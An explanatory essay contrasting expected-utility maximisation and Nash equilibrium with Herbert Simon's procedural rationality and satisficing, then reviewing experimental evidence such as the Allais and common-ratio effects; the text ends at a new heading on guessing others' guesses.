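# Procedural Rationality as an Alternative to Expected-Utility Maximisation in Game Theory

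## What does standard game theory assume about players?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, as when firms set prices, drivers pick a road, or two people haggle over a car. To predict the outcome, a theorist needs a model of the person choosing. In the standard model, a player forms beliefs about what the others will do, then picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is roughly an average of how much she values each possible result, weighted by how likely it is. Economists call such a player VNM-rational, after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who set out axioms for expected-utility maximisation in the 1940s.

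Procedural rationality instead describes a player by the steps she follows to reach a choice. These may be as simple as trying each option a few times and keeping the one that turned out best. The name comes from Herbert Simon, who thought that economists focused too much on what people choose and too little on how they choose it. Procedural rationality and the standard model can give different predictions for the same game. We need a fairly exact account of the standard model to see what procedural rationality gives up.

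### A small game

A strategic game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose without seeing one another's choices. A two-action game from *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998) illustrates most of the important points. Each entry in the payoff table is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

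| | Opponent plays a | Opponent plays b |
|---|---|---|
| She plays a | 2 | 4 |
| She plays b | 3 | 1 |

The game is symmetric, so the opponent faces the same table. For example, *a* could be a wide road and *b* a narrow one, each better without the other driver on it.

A pure strategy is a single action. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, such as playing a and b with probability 1/2 each. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given strategy of the opponent. Here the best response to a is b, which gives a payoff of 3 rather than 2, and the best response to b is a, which gives 4 rather than 1. Each player therefore wants to choose a different action from the other.

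### What the payoff numbers mean

A player who knows what her opponent will do only needs to rank the results. If she is uncertain, she has to compare gambles. Suppose a yields either 2 or 4, and b yields either 3 or 1. Ranking the four results does not settle which gamble is better. She also needs to know how much better one result is than another, and it is not obvious that such a comparison is meaningful.

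Von Neumann and Morgenstern defined utility through preferences over lotteries, which yield different outcomes with known probabilities. They put four conditions on those preferences.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
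- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, then mixing each of them in the same proportion with a third prospect C does not reverse her ranking.

Their theorem is that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that she ranks lotteries by their expected utility. For a lottery L that yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, this is

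EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a choice of holidays to show how utilities are assigned. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff (with Amsterdam otherwise) that would make her indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. The endpoints are arbitrary. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would put Bangkok at 4 and represent the same preferences. Utility is like temperature in that its zero and unit can be chosen freely, so one person's utilities are not comparable with another's.

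The payoffs in the small game are utilities of this kind. The 3 lies two-thirds of the way from 1 to 4, so a player is indifferent between the "3" result for certain and a lottery with a 2/3 chance of the "4" result and a 1/3 chance of the "1" result.

The usual defence of the transitivity axiom is the money pump. A person who ranks B at least as high as A, C at least as high as B, and yet A strictly above C will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to get A back. Continuity seems to hold even when one outcome is death. Few people would say that they would risk their lives for ten dollars at any odds, but the same people will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence is the most problematic axiom, and experiments have found that people violate it in a regular pattern.

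If a player's preferences are consistent in these four ways, the theorem lets a theorist represent her as maximising the expectation of some number. It does not imply that she computes expected utilities or has a number in her head that she is trying to increase, nor does it imply that real people satisfy the axioms. It also leaves open how she arrived at her preferences, which a procedural model is meant to explain.

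It also takes the probabilities as given, which is more reasonable for a roulette wheel than for an opponent's choices. When they aren't given, game theorists rely on the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 gave a longer list of axioms under which a person's preferences reveal both a probability function and a utility function. The probabilities are then her own beliefs, which in a game include beliefs about what the other player will do.

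### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only her own. The small game has two asymmetric equilibria in pure strategies. In one, the first player chooses a and the second chooses b, and in the other they swap. The player who chooses a gets 4 and the player who chooses b gets 3. Nothing in the game indicates which player should choose a.

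There is also a symmetric equilibrium in which both players mix. Let p be the probability that the opponent plays a. On average, a yields 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p and b yields 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. A player will mix only if these payoffs are equal, since otherwise she would always play the better action. Setting them equal gives p = 3/4. So each player chooses a with probability 3/4 and has an expected payoff of 2.5, which is less than either player gets in the pure equilibria.

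At that point a player has no reason of her own to favour 3/4 over any other mixture, because every option gives her an expected payoff of 2.5. Playing a with probability 3/4 keeps her opponent indifferent. This probability depends on the sizes of the payoffs, not only their order. If the 4 in the table is raised to 10, each player still ranks the four results as before, but the equation becomes 10 − 8p = 1 + 2p and the equilibrium probability of a rises to 9/10. Mixed equilibria therefore need the full VNM assumptions, as Osborne and Rubinstein point out, while pure equilibria need only a ranking.

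### What rationality alone implies

People often say that rational players will play a Nash equilibrium. In 1984 two economists, working independently, showed that this does not follow.

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, assumed that players treat their opponents' choices as uncertain events, and that the payoffs and every player's rationality in Savage's sense are common knowledge. Common knowledge of rationality means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, also asked what one can infer about the outcome of a game from the players' rationality and information. Both arrived at the strategies they called rationalizable.

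Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, give a simple definition of rationalizability for two players. A strategy is justifiable if it is optimal given some belief about the opponent. It is rationalizable if that belief gives weight only to opponent strategies that are justifiable by beliefs that give weight only to justifiable strategies of the first player, and so on indefinitely. With two players, the rationalizable strategies are those that survive repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does.

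In the small game, neither action can be deleted. A player can defend a by expecting her opponent to play b. She can defend that expectation by supposing that he expects her to play a, because he thinks she expects him to play b. This chain of beliefs repeats without contradiction, and a chain starting from b works just as well. Both actions are therefore rationalizable, and so is every mixture of them, because each mixture is a best response to the belief that the opponent plays a with probability 3/4. Since the two players' beliefs need not match, any pair of actions can occur. For example, both may choose a, each confident that the other will choose b, and get 2 each, though neither has made an error of reasoning.

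Bernheim gave another example, with four strategies for each player and a single Nash equilibrium, in which common knowledge of rationality eliminates only one strategy on each side. Each player's payoff in equilibrium is 3. If both players instead use only the other two surviving strategies, and are equally likely to guess right, their average payoff is 3.5. Rationalizability can occasionally be stricter than Nash equilibrium, since Pearce found that in games played in stages it often excludes Nash equilibria that look unreasonable. But Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, judged that rationalizability does little to constrain behaviour in most games.

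### What Nash equilibrium adds

Equilibrium requires players to hold correct beliefs as well as to maximise. Mailath separates these two assumptions, maximisation and consistency, and illustrates the difference with a team whose output depends on whoever puts in the least effort. Bruce works hard because he believes that everyone else will, while Sheila slacks because she believes that everyone else will slack. Both are maximising given their beliefs, but this is not an equilibrium because their beliefs are wrong.

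Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, examine how much players must know for their beliefs to be right. They start with an almost trivial case, in which each player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others are choosing. The choices then form a Nash equilibrium. Their main results replace knowledge of choices with knowledge of conjectures, which are each player's probability distributions over what the others will do. On this view, players don't need to randomise. Each player picks a definite action, and a mixed strategy describes the other players' uncertainty about it.

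In Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem for two players, the players' conjectures about each other's actions form a Nash equilibrium if their payoffs, rationality and conjectures are all mutually known. Mutual knowledge requires each player to know these things, but not to know that the other knows them. Many theorists, including Aumann and Brandenburger, had written as if equilibrium analysis needed common knowledge, in which each player also knows that the other knows, and so on indefinitely.

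The small game shows why the theorem holds. The players are called Rowena and Colin, as in Aumann and Brandenburger. If Colin thinks Rowena might play either *a* or *b*, both actions must be best responses to her conjecture about him, because he knows that conjecture and knows she is rational. This requires her to assign probability 3/4 to his playing *a*. She therefore thinks he might play either action, and the same reasoning with the roles reversed shows that he assigns probability 3/4 to her playing *a*. If Colin is instead certain that Rowena will play *a*, she knows this and knows he is rational, so she is certain he will play *b*. Likewise, if he is certain she will play *b*, she is certain he will play *a*. These three pairs of beliefs are the three equilibria found earlier, and no others are possible.

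The theorem, though, establishes an equilibrium in the conjectures, not in the actions. Even with both conjectures at 3/4, Rowena and Colin may both take the wide road.

With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger also require that the conjectures be common knowledge and that the players have a common prior, so that any difference in their probabilities comes from a difference in information. Even with two players, the conditions may be stronger than they appear. *Epistemic conditions for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality* (Polak, 1997) showed that in games of complete information, where the payoffs are common knowledge, the Aumann–Brandenburger conditions imply common knowledge of rationality.

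These conditions are sufficient for equilibrium but not necessary, since players who know very little can reach one by chance. To reach one by reasoning, however, players must know what the others are thinking, and it is hard to see how they would. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows the statistics the salesman has seen on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects her to do, but they say they do not want to make too much of it. Mailath doubted that assuming players know each other's conjectures was much of an advance on simply assuming Nash behaviour.

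Experience is the other possible justification for Nash equilibrium. Bernheim rejected it because players who know that they will meet again are playing a larger game, whose equilibria may be nothing like those of the original. Mailath thought learning was the best justification available, but his learners, unlike the textbook player, drift towards actions that have brought high payoffs without considering that their own behaviour may change what others do later. If he is right, the best justification for Nash equilibrium does not assume that players are fully rational.

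### Three assumptions open to doubt

The standard model is still in use. *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game* (Bairagya and Chakraborty, 2025) states in much the same terms that VNM-rational players who mutually know the game and hold true beliefs about each other reach a Nash equilibrium.

Osborne and Rubinstein question three assumptions that standard game theory makes about a player. The first is full optimisation, which means that she has well-defined preferences and chooses the best strategy available to her. The second is that she understands her situation, so she knows how the outcome depends on her own action and on everyone else's. The third is that she knows what the others are doing. Osborne and Rubinstein stress that in equilibrium this knowledge is simply assumed, and she does not work it out from a theory of how the others behave.

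Osborne and Rubinstein doubt the standard assumptions about players on both experimental and economic grounds. They argue that models built on these assumptions have trouble explaining why firms advertise, why there is a consulting industry, or why some people do better than others who have the same preferences and information. The assumptions can also fail separately, since a player might be perfectly able to optimise but not know what payoffs her actions would bring. Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of a driver who has just moved to a new town and has to choose a route to work. She knows which roads there are and that other people use them, but not which is the most congested, so she cannot work out a best response.

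## What does procedural rationality mean?

The driver in the new town cannot work out a best response, but she can still choose a road sensibly. She might try each one for a few mornings and stick with the quickest, or ask a neighbour. Whether this makes her rational depends on whether we judge rationality by the choice itself or by how she made it.

### Simon's two definitions

Herbert Simon argued in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) that economists and psychologists had meant different things by "rational". Behaviour is substantively rational if it suits a person's goals, given the conditions and constraints she faces. It is procedurally rational if it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation".

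Simon's example is a shopper who wants the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional requirements. Given the price and nutritional content of each food, a standard calculation will find the correct answer. Substantive rationality concerns whether she buys that diet, and procedural rationality concerns how she decides what to buy. If she finds the cheapest diet by luck, she is substantively but not procedurally rational. If she works carefully from a price list that went out of date that morning, she may be procedurally but not substantively rational.

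Simon never said exactly what makes deliberation "appropriate". His closest answer was that a good procedure is efficient, meaning that it finds a good solution with an acceptable amount of computation. Game theorists use "procedurally rational" more loosely, for any player who follows a stated procedure, whether or not the procedure is good.

Substantive rationality had let economists ignore psychology. Once they knew a person's goals and circumstances, they could work out the rational choice without knowing anything else about her mind. Simon thought this worked only when the right choice was easy to see. Anyone can predict whether a person will take a quarter or a dime, but most economic decisions are harder.

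Economists who spent time in company offices after the Second World War found that managers already knew they should keep spending until the last dollar only just paid for itself. But the managers had no way to find out how much the last dollar of advertising had brought in.

Markets with only a few sellers were a deeper problem. The most profitable output for one firm depends on what its rivals produce, so "maximise profit" is not yet an instruction the firm can follow. The nineteenth-century economist Cournot got round this by assuming that each firm observes its rivals' output and treats it as fixed. Simon pointed out that this is an assumption about the firm's procedure, and he thought later solutions also relied on such assumptions. In his view, game theory had only shown how serious the difficulty was. That is a little harsh, since game theorists do have an answer in Nash equilibrium.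 But the players' rationality alone does not lead them to it, as the example of the wide and narrow roads showed.

### Knowing the rules is not enough

The driver and the advertising manager both lack information. A chess player knows the rules and can see the whole board, but she still cannot work out the best move.

A best move exists in chess. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), described every position as one of three types: White can force a win, White can force a draw but no more, or Black can force a win. In principle, one could label all the final positions and work backwards, giving each earlier position the best result that the player to move can force. A VNM-rational player would have done this before her first move, so every game between two such players would end in the same result.

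Chess has too many possible sequences of moves for a player to examine them all. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each player, can go about 10²⁴ ways, which implies roughly 32 legal moves per turn. A computer checking a billion of these sequences per second would need more than 30 million years. For complete games, *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) cites an estimate of 10¹²⁰ and classes chess among the problems for which no person or computer can identify the best option.

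Simon suggested that players look for a good move instead. White picks a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position and goes through Black's possible replies. If one of them spoils the plan, she drops the move and tries another. When Simon tried this on two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. Later research on expert players, which Simon reviewed, similarly found that they seldom considered as many as 100 branches before moving. They relied on a large memory of familiar patterns and stopped searching when they found a good enough move.

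### Satisficing

Simon set out a general procedure of this kind in 1955 and named it satisficing the following year. The level that counts as good enough is the aspiration level. Artinger and colleagues summarise the procedure in three steps:

1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Examine options one at a time, and take the first that meets the level.
3. If none has met it after a fixed period, adjust the level by a set amount and go back to step 2.

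Simon's example was a house sale. A seller might start by asking for at least $18,000 and lower her acceptance price by $1,000 after every three refusals.

| Acceptance price | Offers, in order | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| $18,000 | $14,500, $16,200, $15,800 | Refuses all three |
| $17,000 | $15,000, $16,600, $14,000 | Refuses all three |
| $16,000 | $15,500, $16,400 | Refuses the first, accepts the second |

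She sells for $16,400 after turning down $16,600. If the same eight offers had come in the opposite order, she would have sold for $16,200. A maximiser who could see all eight offers at once would take $16,600 in either order. The result also depends on the details of the procedure. If the seller had started at $15,000, she would have taken the second offer.

One objection is that a seller who is satisfied with $16,000 would still rather have $25,000. Simon replied that she may never face that choice, because offers often come one at a time and she has to answer each before she sees the next. Her aspiration level also tends to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce, so she is unlikely to search forever. She could also respond to a run of bad offers by looking for new options, such as letting the house. Simon thought more persistent people would look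 harder for new options before lowering their aspirations.

Simon also worked out the optimal acceptance price, which on any given day equals the price the seller can expect if she does not sell that day and sets her later acceptance prices optimally. Suppose that she gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and has to sell by the third day. On the third day she must accept any offer, and the average offer is $16,000, so her acceptance price on the second day is $16,000. If she waits until the second day, she has a one-in-three chance of getting $18,000 and otherwise can expect $16,000. That averages about $16,667, which is her acceptance price on the first day.

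The optimal seller therefore also has an acceptance price that she lowers as time passes. To set it, she has to know the probability of every future offer, while the satisficing seller only has to watch the offers arrive. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) allowed that aspiration levels might in the long run adjust until the two sellers behaved alike. So a person who stops searching at some threshold could be following either method.

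### Bounded and procedural rationality

In *Herbert A. Simon and the concept of rationality*, Barros argues that procedural rationality differs from bounded rationality, Simon's better-known term, although people often use the two interchangeably. Bounded rationality means only that, in practice, people have too little knowledge and computing ability to do everything that full rationality requires. Procedural rationality is Simon's positive account of what they do instead, which is to use procedures such as search and satisficing. Barros takes these procedures to be literally algorithms, since Simon developed them while trying to program computers to solve problems as people do.

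The history partly supports this reading. Simon described satisficing in 1955, first used the phrase "bounded rationality" in print in 1957, and introduced procedural rationality only in 1976. Barros quotes Simon's later admission that the case for bounded rationality had been "largely negative", with only hints about what should replace the standard theory. But Simon still described satisficing as bounded rationality after 1976, including in his Nobel lecture. Barros suggests that "bounded rationality", the vaguer term, caught on partly because its vagueness let economists with quite different theories use it.

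The distinction matters for game theory because a player can fail to be fully rational in countless ways. Saying that she cannot calculate a Nash equilibrium rules out one explanation of her behaviour but does not explain how she chooses.

Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, turns this into a standard for theorists. If the people in a model violate some requirement of rationality, and the theorist gives no reasoning procedure that would lead them to do so, Rubinstein calls it "a bad model rather than a model of bounded rationality". The procedure should also make sense and bear some relation to what people do. Trying each action once and keeping the better one would qualify.

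Rubinstein illustrates what the procedure adds with the example of a business school director who wants to admit only applicants whose preferences among a, b and c are transitive. Each applicant says which she prefers in each pair, and the director announces in advance the conditions that her answers must meet. Applicants are willing to lie, but only by following a set procedure. An applicant first checks her honest answers. If they break a condition of the form "if you prefer this, you must prefer that", she reverses the answer in the "must" part. If the new answers meet every condition, she submits them. If no single reversal of this kind works, she answers honestly.

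Suppose an applicant has cyclical preferences: she prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. If the director only asks for transitive answers, she breaks one condition, that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c must prefer a to c. She reverses her last answer and gets in. But the director can add two odd-looking conditions, that anyone who prefers a to both b and c must prefer c to b, and the same with a and c swapped. Reversing her last answer, her only repair, now breaks the first of these, and she gives up.

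An applicant who honestly ranks a above b above c also breaks the new condition, but she responds by saying that she prefers c to b, which meets all the conditions. The director therefore admits everyone with transitive preferences and nobody with cyclical ones, although some of those he admits have to lie. He could not have designed the test if all he knew was that applicants sometimes make mistakes. Rubinstein does not claim that most people follow this exact procedure, but he reports experimental evidence for its two main steps: starting from the truth and reversing the answer that breaks the rule.

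### What a procedure is not

A player with unusual preferences can still be a maximiser. If a driver takes the narrow road because she likes the view, the view is part of her utility and the standard model still applies. Theorists can treat aspiration levels in the same way. Artinger and colleagues describe models in which results below a target have a utility of 0 and all others have a utility of 1. A person with this utility function chooses the option most likely to reach the target, so she must know and compare the chances for every option. The house seller accepts the first offer that is high enough, without comparing it with later offers or learning what they would have been.

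In other models, the player still works out the expected payoff of each action to find the best one, but a random disturbance occasionally leads her to pick a worse one. The house seller's loss from refusing $16,600 and later taking $16,400 came from her rule rather than a random disturbance. If the same offers came in the same order, she would do the same thing every time, so anyone who knows the rule can predict when the loss will happen.

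A procedure is harder to distinguish from optimisation that takes the effort of thinking into account. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives the example of a person who can choose either $100 or a bet on a particular 500-digit number, which pays nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it is not. She can see the number, so in one sense she has all the information she needs, but she can know the number without knowing everything that follows from it, including whether it is prime.

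An economist might say that she should work out the answer if it is worth the effort. Suppose she thinks the number is as likely to be prime as not, and cares only about her average winnings. Without checking, either choice is worth $100 on average. If she checks, she will get $200 half the time and $100 the other half, an average of $150. So she should check if doing so costs less than $50. On this account, people who choose imperfectly are still optimising once the cost of thinking is included.

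But she may not know how much time and effort checking would take. That depends on which method she uses, and finding this out takes effort too. She now has to decide how much effort to put into deciding whether to check, which raises the same difficulty. If finding the best action is too hard for her, it is odd to assume that she can find the best way of looking for it, and adding further levels of decision only moves this assumption up a level.

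Lipman addresses the regress of deciding how to decide by starting with the person's actions and adding every way she could reduce her uncertainty about them. He then adds every way she could reduce her uncertainty about those, and so on. The list may still be growing after infinitely many rounds, but Lipman proves that if the process continues far enough beyond them, it reaches a point where there is nothing left to add. Her options then include every way of thinking harder, and the theorist can assume that she picks the option that looks best to her. The theorist uses this process to find the right description of her problem, and she does not go through it herself.

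This is a good answer to the charge that optimising over procedures makes no sense, but it is less useful for predicting what anyone will do, because the theorist still has to specify how all these options look to the person choosing. Lipman accepts this, and argues that theorists should model limited rationality by modelling people's perceptions, not by postulating a special rule of choice. He says people must choose what seems best to them, since it is hard to see what else could explain their behaviour. This is nearly the opposite of Rubinstein's standard. A defender of procedures could reply that habit and training explain much of people's behaviour, and that a person can follow a rule without having picked it as the best available.

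Simon had a simpler objection to including the cost of thinking: people generally do not know what it is. He later granted that satisficing could be described as stopping computation at the optimal point, but he thought this did not solve the practical problem of finding a usable procedure. Philosophers still discuss the regress. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* describes one response, on which an action is rational if the deliberation that produced it was rational, which is close to Simon's definition. The regress does not arise in a procedural model because the player follows her procedure without first choosing it, so the theorist needs some other reason to think she uses that procedure.

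### Acting "as if"

Even if nobody calculates expected utilities, people may behave as if they did. Milton Friedman made this the standard defence of maximisation in 1953. An expert billiard player makes his shots as if he knew the relevant physics and could quickly solve the equations. Nobody thinks he solves them, but he would not be an expert unless his shots came out roughly as they would if he did. Similarly, firms may act as if they had calculated the most profitable price. Friedman held that theories always have unrealistic assumptions and should be judged by whether their predictions are accurate enough for the purpose. On this view, people's inability to do the calculations is no objection to a theory of maximisation.

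Simon replied in his Nobel lecture that economists were choosing to test their theories only from a distance. Market data would have to do if individual decisions could not be observed. "But we do have microscopes", he said, meaning that researchers can watch people make decisions, even second by second. A theory of maximisation has implications for individual decisions, and wrong predictions about them count against it just as wrong predictions about markets do.

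Simon also questioned Friedman's comparison with physics. The simple law of falling bodies ignores air resistance and still works well for a heavy ball. Simon agreed that it was sensible to use the law there, but it works only where air resistance makes little difference, and in those cases ignoring it is not very unrealistic. Maximisation is simpler than satisficing in that it takes fewer words to state, but it assumes far more about what the human mind can do.

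Simon's most important point was that the market data did not favour maximisation over other explanations. People generally buy less of something when its price goes up, as the theory predicts. But a household that spends $100 a month on beef out of habit will also buy less, 20 pounds at $5 a pound and 10 pounds at $10, whether or not that is the best use of its money. Gary Becker, a firm supporter of the standard theory, had made the same general argument in 1962. Simon went further and said that no pattern in aggregate data required maximisation to explain it, though he admitted that establishing this would take a much longer review.

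Simon (1978), in *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought*, found the same thing in his own work. In 1951 he had used a theorem and fifteen numbered equations to explain why firms hire employees instead of buying each task separately. The underlying argument is simple and requires only that the people involved be reasonable. An employer does not yet know which tasks will need doing, and an employee who does not much mind which ones she does will let the employer decide later.

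The two sides agree that a theory should predict well, but they disagree about what it should have to predict. Artinger and colleagues describe a study of online used-car dealers in which an equilibrium model fits the average price and the spread of prices across the market. Friedman could reasonably count that as a success. But nearly all the dealers set prices much as the house seller did. They started high and cut the price by a set amount after each fixed interval until the car sold. This rule predicts how the price of a particular car will change. It also explains why a dealer may list two almost identical cars at different prices when one has been there longer. Either theory can predict the average price, but predicting what a dealer will do next requires the rule.

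Records of how people search are another kind of evidence. In a 2011 experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin, which Artinger and colleagues also discuss, participants had to work out each option's value and indicate which one they currently preferred as they searched. They moved from worse options to better ones and stopped when they found one above a certain level. This fits satisficing, but a maximiser might also stop at a threshold if searching took effort. A sharper test would change something that affects the optimal threshold, such as the range of values on offer, and check whether people's thresholds move by the same amount as the optimal one.

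In a game, the theorist can look for a change that matters to a maximiser but not to someone following the procedure. For example, raising the 4 in the small game to 10 shifts the mixed Nash equilibrium but does not affect a player who tries each action once and keeps the better one, because she only looks at which payoff was higher.

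## What evidence suggests that people do not maximise expected utility?

Experimenters can also make a change that should not affect a maximiser's choices and see whether it affects people's. The French economist Maurice Allais proposed two such tests in 1953, both of which bear directly on expected utility. Other experiments examine the rest of the standard model, including what players believe about each other's reasoning, which payoffs they look at, and how well they know the consequences of their actions. A maximiser with wrong beliefs could also do badly in these experiments.

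### The Allais choices

Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, illustrate one of Allais's tests with a pair of choices from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A: $3,000 for certain | B: 80% chance of $4,000 |
| Second choice | C: 25% chance of $3,000 | D: 20% chance of $4,000 |

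Many people choose A and then D. To see the problem, set the utility of winning nothing at 0, which is allowed because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary. Someone who prefers A to B must have

u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000).

Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 u(3,000) > 0.2 u(4,000),

so she must also prefer C to D. No utility function produces A and D, however much the person dislikes risk. The axiom at fault is independence. C is a 25% chance of getting A, and D is a 25% chance of getting B, with nothing otherwise. Mixing A and B in the same proportion with the same third prospect should not reverse her ranking, but it does. Economists call this the common-ratio effect, because both probabilities shrink by the same ratio.

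In the Allais paradox, people choose between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If u(0) = 0, an expected-utility maximiser who takes the certain sum must have u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100), or 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500). That person should therefore also prefer an 11% chance of 100 million to a 10% chance of 500 million. Many people who take the certain sum prefer the 10% chance of 500 million, so their choices do not maximise expected utility.

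Blavatskyy and colleagues collected the data from 39 articles on the common-ratio effect. In one of the experiments, which Carlin ran in 1992 with hypothetical prizes of up to $4,000, 53 of 95 people chose consistently with expected utility, 38 chose the equivalent of A and D, and only 4 chose B and C. Across all 143 experimental designs, 85 showed the common-ratio effect, 43 showed no effect and 15 showed the reverse. The Allais paradox appeared less often, in 38 of 81 designs, and was reversed in 16. More than 4,000 people in 19 countries answered nearly all of Kahneman and Tversky's other questions about risk as people had in the 1970s, according to IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020).

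The economist Graham Loomes pointed out that careless mistakes need not be equally common in both directions, so the lopsided count in Carlin's experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. C and D differ in expected utility by only a quarter as much as A and B, so a random error of a given size will more easily reverse the choice between C and D. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser prefers A and C, but errors lead her to pick A only 90% of the time and C only 65% of the time. She will choose A and D, the pattern seen in Allais's subjects, in 31.5% of cases (0.9 × 0.35) and B and C in only 6.5% (0.1 × 0.65).

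McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking 900 people for valuations instead of choices. In the example above, a person would name the certain sum that is as good as B, and then the prize for which a 25% chance of winning is as good as D. An expected-utility maximiser should give the same figure both times. The researchers found no systematic preference of the kind Allais described.

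Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations are also biased when people make errors. They defend choice experiments but use a stricter test, which counts the effect only if more than half of choices favour A over B and more than half favour D over C. The error-prone maximiser above would not pass, because she still picks C more often than D. By this standard, 41% of the 143 designs show the common-ratio effect and 7% show the reverse, but in McGranaghan and colleagues' own data both figures are 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the difference to the gambles used, because earlier experimenters mostly kept to a narrow range of prizes and probabilities where the effect is strong. Independence seems to fail reliably for some gambles, but far from generally.

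### Risk or complexity?

People who choose A and D might value certainty for its own sake, or they might find gambles hard to evaluate and be making a mistake. Oprea (2024) argues in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* that mistakes explain much of what economists have taken for attitudes to risk.

Oprea showed participants sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 held nothing. As a lottery, the set paid the contents of one box picked at random. As a "mirror", it paid the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. Anyone who values the mirror at some other amount has made a mistake, since there is no risk to like or dislike.

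With lotteries, participants overvalued small chances of winning and undervalued large ones, and did the opposite with losses. They also gave losses more weight than gains of the same size. These patterns are the main evidence for prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and treat small probabilities as if they were larger. Participants made the same errors with mirrors, and those who made the largest errors with mirrors also tended to depart furthest from expected value with lotteries. Oprea did not test the Allais choices themselves.

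The main criticism of Oprea's experiment is that the participants were confused. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and found that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The rest mostly valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn adds that careless answers tend to fall near the middle of the scale, which is too high for a 10% share of $25 and too low for a 90% share. Carelessness alone can therefore produce the pattern prospect theory predicts. About 21% of Oprea's participants valued a plainly worse prospect more highly than a better one, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

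Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among participants with no comprehension errors, the average valuation of mirrors still departs from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts, as do about three-quarters of the individual errors. Both accounts can be true, because the typical participant who understood the task valued the mirrors correctly, while a minority made errors that mostly fit prospect theory. But careless answers near the middle of the scale would also shift the average, so the reply does not fully answer Simonsohn's point.

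Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, made the same kind of comparison for the common-ratio effect, using choices between two options instead of valuations. They measured how much more often people chose the safer option before both probabilities were scaled down than after. In their main experiment, with 999 people, this gap was 17 percentage points for lotteries and 14 points for riskless versions of the same problems. Taken alone, this would strongly support Oprea. Among other participants, who had to write down what each ticket in an option would pay before they chose, the gap was 15 points for lotteries but only 6 points for the riskless problems. These participants mistook about one in eight riskless problems for a gamble. The gap was 23 points in those problems and 4 points in the other riskless problems.

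So most of the apparent common-ratio effect without risk came from people who thought there was a risk, which is good evidence that faulty arithmetic alone does not explain the effect. People may still make errors when choosing between lotteries, and the way an experimenter presents the lotteries clearly matters. Blavatskyy and colleagues include an experiment by Leland and colleagues that offered real prizes of up to $40. In it, 54 of 137 people showed the common-ratio pattern when the display was minimal, but only 11 did when the display was designed to make the comparison transparent.

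Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, thinks the two sides have set up a false choice between complexity and prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never said that their patterns were rational or confined to risk. They derived them partly from general facts about perception, such as people's tendency to notice changes more than absolute levels. If complexity makes people weight probabilities oddly, that helps to explain prospect theory and is no reason to discard it. Expected utility describes the choices badly on either account. The dispute matters more for welfare, because a government that wants to respect people's preferences has little reason to defer to choices they make by mistake.

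### Guessing what others will guess

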